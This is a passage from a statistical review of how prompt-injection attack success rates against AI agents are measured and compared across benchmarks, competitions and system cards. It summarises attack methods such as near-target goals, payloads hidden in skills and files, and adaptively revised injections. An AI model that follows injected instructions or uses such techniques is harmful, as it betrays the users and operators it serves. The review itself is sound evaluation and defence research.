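The correlation within models is more relevant to comparing contexts, because the model stays the same while the task changes. It doesn't support the idea that coding is risky because it takes longer. Length could still matter, because INFUSE's longer tasks may also differ from its shorter ones in their files, instructions and compatible attacks, and these differences could cancel out an effect of length. *Where You Inject Matters* found that agents on shorter tasks were easier to attack, so even the direction of any effect is uncertain. Nguyen and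 colleagues treat their correlations as a reason to run controlled experiments.

### How close the attack goal lies to the user's task

In these breakdowns, attack goals change together with tools and user tasks. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept AgentDojo's tasks and tools but changed the attack goals. For example, when a user asks a banking agent to set up a recurring payment, one of AgentDojo's own goals is to change the user's password. A "near-target" goal stays closer to the request. It might be incorrect, such as scheduling the payment for the wrong day, or harmful, such as increasing the amount.

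The study also used AgentDyn, a benchmark with suites for shopping, GitHub and daily life. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Attack goal | AgentDojo, one attempt | AgentDojo, at least one success in three attempts | AgentDyn, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own | 0.8% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| Near-target, incorrect | 13.7% | 32.4% | 14.4% |
| Near-target, harmful | 2.1% | 5.7% | 9.5% |

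On AgentDojo, single attempts against each of the seven models in the study succeeded more often with incorrect near-target goals than with the benchmark's own goals. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate rose from 0.8% to 13.7%. The attacks also differed in ways other than how close the goal was to the user's task, so closeness may not explain the whole increase.

A language model wrote the near-target attacks after seeing the user's request and a correct next step, while AgentDojo's designers wrote its goals for a whole suite. Gong and colleagues also discarded near-target attacks if another model failed to carry out the requested action when told to do so. They drew AgentDojo's goals at random and describe no such filter for them.

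The scoring also differed. A near-target attack that asked for a tool call counted as successful if the agent called the right tool with the key details. AgentDojo's own goals counted as successful only if they passed the suite's original check, which is based on what changed in the simulated environment. This check is stricter for goals with several parts, such as booking the Paris hotel and also sending personal details.

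All three single-attempt rates on AgentDojo are calculated per place where a payload could be inserted, counting only places the agent reached in runs without an attack. AgentDojo's original rates are calculated per pair of user task and attack goal, so the 13.7% is not comparable with the 92% for Slack, even though both come from AgentDojo's tasks.

The successful attacks also differ in severity, since a payment on the wrong day is usually less serious than a changed password. Gong and colleagues caution that their results don't show that near-target attacks would help an attacker with a fixed objective.

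Comparing the two near-target sets avoids some of these problems, because the researchers used similar procedures to write and score them. Harmful near-target attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol on AgentDojo succeeded only 2.1% of the time, so being close to the user's task wasn't enough for a high success rate. Closeness may have helped mainly when the requested change looked harmless. The pattern was weaker on AgentDyn, where harmful near-target attacks succeeded 9.5% of the time, so it probably also depends on the tasks.

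The study still gives a strong reason to doubt breakdowns by domain. Moving from AgentDojo to AgentDyn changed GPT-5.6 Sol's attack success rate by less than one percentage point with incorrect near-target goals, while changing the type of goal within AgentDojo changed the rate by almost 13 points. If the designers of a coding suite preferred small changes to the user's task and those of a finance suite preferred obvious hijacking, that difference alone could produce a large gap between the domains.

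### Balanced and unbalanced breakdowns

One benchmark can contain both fair and unfair comparisons. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (Liao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studies skills, which are packages of instructions, code and reference files that an agent loads for a particular job. In the paper's attacks, one malicious skill plants something in a saved file, and another uses it in a later session.

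The researchers built 30 scenarios across ten business domains. For each scenario they wrote three types of attack, and they hid each type in three places: the first skill's instructions, its code and its reference files. This gave 270 cases, which they ran on seven models.

Attacks succeeded in 70.2% of runs when the researchers hid them in code, 63.2% in reference files and 60.8% in instructions. Every scenario appears equally often with each hiding place, so an unequal mix of scenarios can't explain these differences. But the payloads for code may have been better written, because each hiding place needed its own version. The ranking of hiding places also varied between models. GPT-5.4 was most vulnerable to attacks in instructions (76.7%) and least vulnerable to attacks in code (61.1%).

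The breakdown by file format isn't balanced in this way. The share of runs in which the attack did its damage through the saved file, as planned, ranged from 36.5% to 69.8% across ten formats. Liao and colleagues do not treat these differences as independent effects of format, because the formats also differ in their number of cases, their business workflows and how the skills work.

The paper is similarly cautious about attacks that damage software, which had the highest success rate of any type of harm, at 88.9%. This category has only nine cases, which could all come from one scenario because each scenario supplies nine. Running them on seven models produced 63 results but no new scenarios.

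### What breakdowns are good for

A breakdown of attack success rates can be useful even if it doesn't show why the rates differ. Nguyen and colleagues used INFUSE's per-task rates to choose up to ten tasks for testing defences, because a defence can't show much benefit where attacks already fail. On this subset, which used 20 of the attacks, attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time without a defence, compared with 19.6% on the full benchmark. Explicit instructions to ignore commands found in files and other data cut the subset's rate to 14.3%. The researchers warn that the size of this reduction may not carry over to the full benchmark, since they deliberately chose vulnerable tasks.

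Breakdowns can also support predictions. For each model, Sakib and colleagues used results from three AgentDojo suites to predict whether tool outputs or tool descriptions would be the riskier placement in the fourth. They were right in 76.9% of 52 cases (95% interval about 60% to 92%, allowing for clustering by model). A red team with little time could use this pattern to decide which placement to test first in a new domain. It would have to test each model separately, because the pattern carried over much less well to models from another provider.

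AgentDojo's surprisingly high attack success rate for Slack raises the possibility that an attacker gains from controlling more of what the agent reads. Researchers could test this with a simple crossed experiment that surrounds the same payload with varying amounts of harmless text in several suites.

Some defenders of breakdowns would also keep the differences between payloads, because total risk includes the way real attackers adapt to their targets. This is right when a benchmark's attacks resemble those an agent will face in use, but the benchmarks described here offer little evidence that theirs do. AgentDojo gives every goal in a suite equal weight, although a thief would presumably try to steal money more often than to book someone an expensive hotel. INFUSE's researchers wrote their 56 attacks by hand, and Liao and colleagues gave each type of attack 90 cases. These are sensible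 ways to cover many kinds of attack, but they don't measure how common each kind is. A company with its own incident records could better estimate its total risk by weighting the published rate for each goal by how often it sees that goal, as long as the benchmark tested those goals in a similar context.

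## Unequal effort and unequal scoring in competitions and adaptive tests

AgentDojo and similar benchmarks run a fixed list of attacks. In a competition or an adaptive test, attackers see how an agent responds and try again, as real attackers do. The results are more realistic, but they depend on how hard the attackers tried. If attackers put more work into one context, or the scoring there is more lenient toward them, its attack success rate will be higher even if the agent is no more vulnerable.

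### Who attacked what in a public competition

The competition behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* gave its participants a lot of freedom. Gray Swan, an AI security company, hosted it and offered $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of them succeeded. The organisers built scenarios for three settings: agents that call tools such as email or a calendar, coding agents, and agents that operate a computer through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. Four of the 41 scenarios were part of a pilot and don't count towards these rates:

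| Setting | Scenarios built | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 18 | 4.82% | 4.68% to 4.96% |
| Computer use | 8 | 3.13% | 2.96% to 3.31% |
| Coding | 15 | 2.51% | 2.41% to 2.62% |

The intervals are narrow because each setting had tens of thousands of attempts, but those attempts covered few scenarios. If attempts at the same scenario had a correlation of only 0.05, any number of attempts at the eight computer-use scenarios would give no more information than 160 independent attempts. The interval for computer use would then be about 1% to 7%, which includes the rates for both other settings.

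To spread attackers across models, the organisers showed each participant the models under random names in alphabetical order, so the default choice was effectively random. Most models had 130 to 160 different attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear correlation between a model's number of attackers and its attack success rate.

However, participants chose their scenarios freely, which could have raised or lowered a setting's rate. People who want a prize may choose easy scenarios, which raises the rate, or keep trying the ones where nobody has succeeded, which lowers it. Suppose tool use and coding each had one scenario where 10% of attempts succeed and one where 1% do. If 80% of the tool-use attempts but only 20% of the coding attempts went to the easier scenario, the rates would be 8.2% and 2.8%. Giving both scenarios equal weight would make both rates 5.5%.

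Participants' skill may also have differed between settings. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so a few experts could have raised the rate in whichever setting they preferred.

The mix of models also differed, because three models couldn't process images and were left out of the computer-use scenarios. In those scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an attack success rate of 16.2%. If it received a tenth of the attempts, it accounted for about half of the successful attacks, and the other nine models averaged about 1.7%. That average is lower than the overall rate for coding, although leaving Gemini out would lower the coding rate too.

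Comparing settings within each model avoids this problem. Dziemian and colleagues write that tool use was the most vulnerable setting for every model except Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks on that model succeeded 0.6% of the time in tool use and 1.1% in computer use. But they also report rates of 8.9% in tool use and 16.2% in computer use for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so there were at least two exceptions.

The scenarios weren't equally realistic, even for the same model. The organisers based the coding scenarios on transcripts of real coding agents, while a language model simulated some of the tool outputs in the tool-use scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the attack success rate for coding may be low because real transcripts look more like the data developers use in safety training. If so, the low rate partly results from how the organisers built the scenarios, and more realistic tool-use scenarios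 might have had a lower rate too.

After the competition, the researchers reran up to nine successful attacks from each combination of model and scenario, a total of 2,679, against every model that could run them. This gave the models a much more equal set of attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the most vulnerable model in the competition by a wide margin, with an attack success rate of 8.5%. In the rerun, attacks succeeded against it 45% of the time, compared with 53% for Qwen3 VL 235B and 51% for Nova 1 Premier. Some of Gemini's apparent weakness may therefore have come from the attacks that participants happened to use against it. The rerun is also biased, because most of its attacks had originally succeeded against the more vulnerable models. The researchers moved attacks between models but not between settings, so the rerun can't show whether coding would still have had the lowest rate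 if participants had put equal effort into each setting.

### What counted as a success

The competition judged attacks with two checks. A program checked whether the agent took the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria, always including whether the reply concealed the attack. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 required the attack to pass both checks, seven used only the action check, and two used only the reply check.

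The reply check lowered the measured success rates substantially, and by different amounts for different models. About 16% of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the action check, and about 53% of those also passed the reply check, which gives an overall rate of 8.5%. Without the reply check, Gemini's rate would have been roughly twice as high. Claude Opus 4.5's would have been roughly four times as high, because only 24% of the attacks that passed the action check also passed the reply check.

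A setting with more action-only scenarios would therefore tend to have a higher rate, even if its agents took harmful actions no more often. Dziemian and colleagues give the number of scenarios with each kind of scoring only for the competition as a whole, so readers can't tell how much this contributed to the differences between settings. The two kinds of scoring also measure different harms. A stolen password is a serious loss even if the agent mentions sending it, but an attacker who needs several days of access also has to stay hidden.

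Participants decided which attempts to submit for judging, and unsubmitted attempts counted as failures. Successes made up 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. If participants in one setting were more willing to submit promising results, that setting's success rate per attempt would be higher for this reason alone.

### How the attack budget changes what a rate measures

An attack budget is the number of attempts, or the amount of time or computation, that an attacker is allowed. If a single attempt at a scenario succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is:

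$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The term $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that every attempt fails. Even a tiny chance of success per attempt becomes large with enough attempts:

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 64 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 6% | 32% |
| 1% | 10% | 47% | 98% |
| 10% | 65% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

The last column comes from a case that Chouldechova and colleagues analysed. A jailbreaking study reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for an established one, both against Llama 2 13B Chat. The new method produced 392 responses to each harmful request, eight at each of 49 model settings, and a scoring program picked the most promising one. The established method refined its prompt over 500 steps but then produced a single response. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts, so the study compared two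 different estimands.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested the effect of repetition alone. They took 160 supposedly harmful requests from another study, left them unchanged, and generated 50 responses to each from Llama 2 7B Chat at a setting that makes its output very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged harmful. In the original study, the success rate was 31% with one response per request and no attack, and 88% for the best attack with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but most of the best attack's apparent advantage could have come from the extra attempts.

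The formula applies to a single scenario and can be badly wrong for an average over many scenarios. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success in every coding scenario, while in customer service, attempts always succeed in one scenario in ten and never succeed in the rest. With one attempt per scenario, customer service has the higher success rate, 10% against 5%. With 25 attempts per scenario, the rate in coding rises to 72%, while customer service stays at 10%. Giving both contexts the same number of attempts makes the comparison fair, but the number chosen can still determine which context looks more vulnerable.

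Real attacks vary in this way. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported an average success rate of 57% across five attack goals. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. If every attack had started with a 57% chance, almost all of them would have succeeded at least once in 25 attempts. Some must have had very little chance of success even with many repeats.

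### Attackers who learn from failure

The formula also assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, but an attacker who learns from failures can do better than that. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, measured this with prompt injections against browser agents, most of which came from real websites. They sampled 1,024 tasks and first tried each injection exactly as they had found it. If it failed, a language model studied the agent's response and another revised the attack, for up to 64 attempts in total. These are the shares of tasks on which an attack succeeded:

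| Agent's model | Original injection | Answer-only goals, up to 64 attempts | State-changing goals, up to 64 attempts | All goals, up to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 40.57% | 7.90% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 81.43% | 28.52% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 86.00% | 59.45% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 96.86% | 83.51% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 98.00% | 82.13% | 93.55% |
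| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 96.86% | 90.03% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 97.00% | 91.41% | 95.41% |

Repetition alone can't explain the result for GPT-5.5, so the revisions must have made the attacks more effective. If the researchers had simply replayed the original injections 64 times, a 0.49% chance per attempt would have led to success on at most 27% of tasks, and on fewer if the chance varied between tasks. Only five original injections succeeded, so the true chance could be as high as about 1.1%, but even that would raise the limit to only 52%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the same calculation gives a limit of 73%, far above the observed 31%, so its results don't show whether revision helped more than repetition would have.

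Results from the original injections would also have been a poor basis for ranking the models. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 both looked almost immune to them, but once attackers adapted, attacks succeeded on 65% of tasks for one and 95% for the other. Two deployment contexts could likewise look equally safe against fixed attacks and differ just as much against adaptive ones.

The attacker's goal also mattered. An answer-only goal succeeds if the agent gives the user the answer the attacker wants, while a state-changing goal requires the agent to change something in the application, for example by sending a message. Claude Sonnet 5 was about five times as vulnerable to answer-only goals as to state-changing ones. Suppose a red team tested it on forums with 90% answer-only goals and on checkout pages with 10%. At the rates in the table, attacks would succeed 37% of the time on forums and 11% on checkout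 pages, even if the type of website made no difference. For Kimi K2, the rates would be 96% and 92%, so the same imbalance would have little effect.

CAISI had already shown the value of new attacks in a January 2025 report on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for this model on some of AgentDojo's Workspace tasks and tested them on others. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. Using new attacks in one context and old ones in another could therefore create a gap of 70 percentage points.

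The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three suites, although the team had developed them only in Workspace. The attacks probably exploited weaknesses of the model more than features of office work. This suggests that evaluators can sometimes use one set of strong attacks in every context, which would help them compare contexts. In a later article, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI recommended competitions as a source of such attacks, because evaluators learn less and less about robust models from older ones.

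### Rates by surface in system cards

Some developers' system cards now give separate rates for coding, computer use and browser use, which they call surfaces. A fair comparison needs similar scenarios, equal numbers of attempts and the same safeguards on each surface. Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, show how much the last two matter. The figures for coding and computer use with up to 200 attempts come from Superalign, and those for browser use from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of a later Anthropic card:

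| Test of Claude Opus 4.6 | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 attempts | 0% | 0% |
| Computer use, one attempt | 17.8% | Not given |
| Computer use, 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Browser use, 148 cases | 80.4% | 7.4% |

Without safeguards, computer use with 200 attempts and browser use look about equally vulnerable. With safeguards, the attack success rate is about 50 percentage points higher in computer use. Two companies, one running the model with Anthropic's safeguards and one without, could therefore draw opposite conclusions about whether the surface matters. The comparison is rough because the summary doesn't state how many attempts each browser case allowed.

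The coding and computer use results match on number of attempts and safeguards, and the gap between 0% and 78.6% is far too large for a slightly stronger attack to explain. The gap still isn't an estimate of the effect of the surface, because the scenarios differed and the coding agent worked in a constrained environment.

Rates for the same surface can also be hard to compare across cards. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy summarising Anthropic's June card for Fable 5, gives the newer Claude Opus 4.8 a rate of 2.09% in coding, also with 200 attempts per scenario. The increase from Opus 4.6's rate of 0% could reflect a more vulnerable model, stronger attacks or different scenarios. Comparing Opus 4.8 with Fable 5, which had a rate of 0.41%, is safer because both figures come from the June card.

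Attacks on newer models can succeed too rarely for a useful comparison. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, that is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3% if the scenarios are independent. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had one failure in 148 browser cases without safeguards, so the two results are statistically indistinguishable. Opus 5 did worse on a general benchmark from Gray Swan, where 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The browser test and the Gray Swan benchmark used different attacks, so the lower rate in browsers doesn't show that browsing is the safer use.

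### When the judge makes different mistakes in each context

Even when attack effort is equal across contexts, the judge's errors can create a difference in measured success rates. Let $\alpha$ be the true attack success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that it counts as successful, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successful.

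An attempt succeeds with probability $\alpha$, and the judge then counts it with probability TPR. It fails with probability $1-\alpha$, and the judge then counts it with probability FPR. Adding the two gives the success rate that the study should expect to measure:

$$E(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose 10% of attacks truly succeed in both coding and customer service, but the judge is more lenient in coding:

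| | Coding | Customer service |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 10% | 10% |
| TPR | 92% | 71% |
| FPR | 12% | 1% |
| Contribution of successful attacks | 9.2 points | 7.1 points |
| Contribution of failed attacks | 10.8 points | 0.9 points |
| Measured success rate | 20% | 8% |

The judge's errors alone have produced the same gap as in the hypothetical red-team report, which gave 20% for coding and 8% for customer service. Most of the gap comes from false positives, because nine in ten attacks fail and the judge can mistake any of those failures for a success. When true success rates are very low, false positives can account for most reported successes. A judge with a false positive rate of 5% would report a success rate of at least 5% even if no attack worked, which is more than the 3.2% for the whole public competition.

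A judge that is equally accurate in both contexts can still create a false difference between them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time about each. For the first system, the judge catches 76% of successes (the true positive rate, TPR) and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes (the false positive rate, FPR), so the measured success rate is 46%. For the second, the TPR is 90% and the FPR is 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. If the TPR and FPR are the same in both contexts, the expected gap is the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR, so an imperfect judge that is better than chance shrinks the expected gap but doesn't reverse it.

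Judges make different mistakes with different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreaking study in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Another study they cite found lower measured success rates when models wrote longer responses, which might also be due to the judge. If coding agents produce longer outputs than customer-service agents, this could distort a comparison between them.

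The most detailed evidence comes from ordinary coding work rather than attacks. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) asked three language models whether patches from 35 coding agents had fixed 250 real software problems, and compared their verdicts with the results of software tests. Depending on which agent wrote the patches, GPT-6 Sol wrongly accepted between 2% and 69% of those that failed, and Gemini 3.5 Flash between 7.5% and 95%. The extremes are uncertain because some agents had few failed patches, but the three models were clearly more lenient towards some agents than others. They tended to accept failed patches more often from the more capable agents, even on the same problems.

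Judges' errors also depended on whether other agents had solved the task, but in opposite directions for coding and web tasks. In coding, judges were less likely to accept a failed patch if many other agents had solved the problem. On web tasks, they accepted about 12% of failures when no other agent had solved the task and 23% to 26% when at least one had. In a comparison of two customer-service agents, one judge reversed a nine-point difference because it penalised a habit that did not affect the official score.

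Attack studies may have smaller errors than these, because a program can often check whether an agent sent an email or deleted a file. The risk of error is greater when a language model decides whether a reply was misleading or a change to code was harmful. Correcting for the judge's errors with rates measured in another context can make a comparison less accurate. When Li used the judge's error rates for an older coding agent to correct the results of its successor, the average error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

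### Success without an attack

An agent may also do what the attacker wants without being attacked. A code-review agent would approve some changes even without an injected instruction, and if approval is the attack goal, a study will count these approvals as successful attacks. To find out how often this happens, a red team has to run the same tasks without the payload.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LongPIBench*, did this for long documents. In code review, the attacker wanted the model to approve a change. In email summaries, the goal was to get an attacker's link into the summary, which hardly ever happens by accident. These are results for two models on 100 synthetic documents per task:

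| Model and attack | Task | No attack | With attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, simplest attack | Code review | 13% | 34% | 21 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simplest attack | Email summary | 0% | 21% | 21 points |
| GPT-4.1, simplest attack | Code review | 27% | 30% | 3 points |
| GPT-4.1, simplest attack | Email summary | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| GPT-4.1, strongest hand-written attack | Code review | 27% | 86% | 59 points |
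| GPT-4.1, strongest hand-written attack | Email summary | 0% | 68% | 68 points |

With the simplest attack, Llama 3.1 8B appears more vulnerable in code review, by 34% to 21%, but the difference disappears after subtracting the rate without an attack. For GPT-4.1, nearly all of the 30% in code review comes from approvals the model would probably have given anyway.

With the strongest hand-written attack on GPT-4.1, subtraction reverses the order of the two tasks, putting email ahead of code review. But subtraction still counts the 27% of code review documents that the model would have approved anyway, where an attack can't change the outcome. Among the other 73%, the attack changed the outcome in about 81% of cases, assuming it never prevented an approval. That is higher than the 68% for email, which puts code review first again. A company estimating its losses needs the 59-point difference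 for code review, which measures the additional harm per attack. The 81% measures how often the attack works when it can change the outcome, which is closer to what most people mean by vulnerability. With 100 documents per task, neither ordering is certain.

These tests gave a model one long document at a time, so the rates may not carry over to agents that use tools. But the problem will arise wherever the harmful action is also part of the agent's ordinary work, such as approving a refund or marking an email as read. Attack goals for customer service may include such actions more often than attack goals for coding.

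Runs without an attack can also reveal judge error. If the harmful outcome can't happen by accident, any success the judge reports in a clean run is a false positive, so the rate of these reports estimates the judge's FPR. The estimate may be too low for attacked runs, where an agent that quotes the payload to warn the user could confuse the judge. BrowseSafe++ has most of what this test needs, because each attacked page has a clean copy that differs only in lacking the injection. Chen and colleagues used the copies to test whether models can detect attacks. GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate of the general-purpose models, wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of the clean pages.

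## What statistical adjustment can and cannot repair

When attacks, effort or scoring differ between contexts, an analyst who recorded those differences can try to adjust for them afterwards. Standardisation does this by comparing attacks of the same type, and regression can adjust for many features at once. Whether either method works depends on which combinations of attack and context the study tried. In one recent benchmark, for example, the data couldn't support the comparison.

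### The ActBench reanalysis

In *ActBench*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) published 300 pairs of test cases for agents that work with files, web services and stored memory. Each pair has an ordinary task and a copy with a payload added. The researchers recorded 24,000 runs across 20 combinations of 15 models and six agent programs.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, reanalysed these runs to find out which carrier delivers the payloads that succeed. The carrier is the part of the deployment context where the agent meets the payload. They could label the carrier in 266 pairs. Responses from web services carried 225 of the payloads, the agent's memory 15, tool descriptions 14 and workspace files 12. Their plan required at least 30 pairs per carrier, so they merged the last three into one "local" class.

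| | Service responses | Local carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled task pairs | 225 (84.6%) | 41 (15.4%) |
| Attack runs | 13,500 | 2,460 |
| Successful attacks | 7,810 (84.9% of the total) | 1,389 (15.1%) |
| Attack success rate | 57.9% | 56.5% |
| Runs in which the analysis located the payload | 96.7% | 69.3% |
| Attack success rate in those runs | 58.5% | 65.8% |
| Failure rate on the ordinary tasks, with no payload | 13.5% | 8.8% |

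Service responses carried 84.9% of successful attacks, but they also made up 84.6% of the labelled pairs, and each pair had the same number of attack runs. They would have accounted for about 85% of the successes even if the carrier made no difference. Reporting the 84.9% figure alone would be accurate, but readers would probably conclude that service responses are the dangerous carrier.

The attack success rates per run are almost equal, but differences between the payloads could be masking an effect of the carrier. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore fitted a regression that adjusted for the type of harmful behaviour and the attack method. The odds of success were 1.15 times as high for service responses as for local carriers, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02. If attacks through local carriers succeed 56% of the time, that interval corresponds to a success rate of about 45% to 72% for service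 responses.

The interval is wide partly because attack method and carrier were nearly collinear. Every method except context injection appeared with only one kind of carrier, so any difference involving those methods could come from the method or the carrier. Context injection appeared in 195 service pairs and 12 local ones. Comparisons of carriers within a method therefore rest on those 12 local pairs, and running them thousands more times would not add new pairs.

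Counting only the runs in which the agent met the payload reverses the order, with local carriers at 65.8% and service responses at 58.5%, but the analysis selected these runs differently for the two groups. It searched each transcript for the payload's text. For service responses it accepted a match with any part of the altered field, including harmless original text, while for local carriers it accepted only the altered passages. It located the payload much less often for local carriers. Attacks also succeeded in 35% of the local runs in which the search found nothing, so the agent had probably met the payload in many of those runs too.

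Agents failed 13.5% of the ordinary tasks paired with service attacks and 8.8% of those paired with local attacks. No payload was present, so the tasks or their environments must have differed in other ways, which is another reason for caution.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp rightly draw no conclusion about the direction of the effect, because the data are compatible with a large effect either way. When they scored attacks from system logs alone, the adjusted odds ratio fell from above 1 to 0.90 (0.47 to 1.70).

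The regression didn't address a problem with how Yao and colleagues wrote their payloads. For each case, a language model revised the payload until the attack fully succeeded without spoiling the user's task, or until the search reached its limit. If agents resisted one carrier more than another, the model may have revised that carrier's payloads more, which would hide the resistance.

### How regression adjusts for payloads

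Logistic regression is the usual tool for outcomes that either succeed or fail. A simple version for two contexts and two types of payload is:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{coding} + \beta_2\,\text{memory}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that an attack succeeds. The variable "coding" is 1 for a coding agent and 0 for a finance agent, and "memory" is 1 if the payload works through the agent's long-term memory and 0 otherwise. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps every predicted rate between 0 and 1. The analyst chooses the coefficients that make the observed results most likely.

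Raising $e$ to the power $\beta_1$ gives the odds ratio for coding against finance among payloads of the same type. Suppose a red team obtained these invented results:

| Payload type | Coding | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | 10% |
| Memory-based | 50% | Not tested |

For ordinary payloads, the odds of success are 0.25 in coding and 0.11 in finance, so the odds ratio is 2.25, while the ratio of the success rates is 2. An odds ratio of 2.25 can mean an increase in the success rate from 1% to 2.2%, from 10% to 20%, or from 50% to 69%. Readers given only the odds ratio therefore cannot work out how many more attacks would succeed.

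Regression is useful because it can adjust for many features at once. Ten features with two levels each make 1,024 combinations, and most red teams would have no attacks in most of them. A regression with one coefficient per feature needs only ten coefficients, plus one for context, because it assumes that each feature multiplies the odds of success by the same amount whatever the other features are.

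That assumption also fills the empty cell in the table. If coding multiplies the odds by 2.25 for every payload, the odds for memory-based attacks in finance must be 1 divided by 2.25, or a success rate of 31%. Assuming instead that coding adds ten percentage points to every rate would give 40%, and assuming that it doubles every rate would give 25%. All three models fit the three tested cells perfectly, so the results give no basis for choosing between them.

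With 10,000 independent attempts in each tested cell, the logistic regression's interval for the missing rate would run from 29% to 33%, which excludes both rival predictions. That interval accounts for sampling error under the model's assumption, but not for the chance that the assumption is wrong.

Adding an interaction term would let the effect of the coding context differ between payload types. Estimating that term requires data from memory-based attacks in finance, which the team did not run. Leaving the term out sets it to zero, which assumes that the effect is the same for every payload type.

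### Random effects and partial pooling

Red-team data also have scenarios that vary in difficulty, often with few runs each. A multilevel, or hierarchical, model handles this by giving every scenario $j$ its own adjustment, $u_j$:

$$\log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{coding}_j + u_j, \qquad u_j \sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

The scenario adjustments are called random effects because the model treats them as draws from a bell curve whose width, $\sigma$, is estimated from the data. The model partially pools the scenarios, so the estimate for a scenario with only three runs moves most of the way towards the average for its context.

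Random effects handle clustering well, so the uncertainty in $\beta_1$ reflects the number of scenarios as well as the number of runs. But they don't make the scenarios comparable. If the team happened to write easier scenarios for coding, the model can't separate their easiness from the effect of coding, because each scenario belongs to only one context.

A Bayesian analyst also states a prior, a distribution for each coefficient before seeing the data. If the analyst gives the interaction a bell-shaped prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, instead of leaving it out, the interval for memory-based attacks in finance, an empty cell, widens from 29–33% to about 14–54%. The wider interval better reflects the uncertainty, but nearly all of its width comes from the prior, and further attempts in the other cells would hardly narrow it.

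### A model fitted to planned variation

Government institutes from eight countries and the European Commission used this kind of model in a joint test of agents, reported in January 2026. One part of the test measured how often two open-source models solved hacking challenges (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). "Success" there means that an agent completed its task, not that an attacker defeated an agent.

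The testers ran each model on 40 challenges from the Cybench benchmark and 79 from the Intercode benchmark, normally with ten attempts per challenge. They then varied the settings one at a time, such as the prompt, the available tools and the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. They analysed the results with HiBayES, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for hierarchical Bayesian models. The best-fitting version nested challenges within benchmarks and partially pooled the effects of the two models. Its priors had a standard deviation of 1 for main effects and 0.5 for interactions.

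The choice of benchmark had the largest effect. With the standard prompt, one model solved 67.5% of Intercode challenges and 10.5% of Cybench challenges, and the other solved 56.5% and 8.2%. Changing the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect. Because the same two models attempted both sets of challenges with the same tools and limits, this is much better evidence than a comparison of two separate reports. But the benchmark effect combines every difference between the two sets of challenges, much as a "coding" effect would, and the statistical model can't separate the effects of those differences.

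Raising the temperature, which makes output more random, lowered one model's success rate but did not affect the other's. This interaction between model and temperature could come from a difference between the models or from their other settings. The testers had given the unaffected model two extra settings that limit unlikely words, and Seah and colleagues suggest that these reduced its sensitivity to temperature. Each model ran with only one version of those settings, so no regression on these results could separate the two explanations.

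### Instruction properties that nobody manipulated

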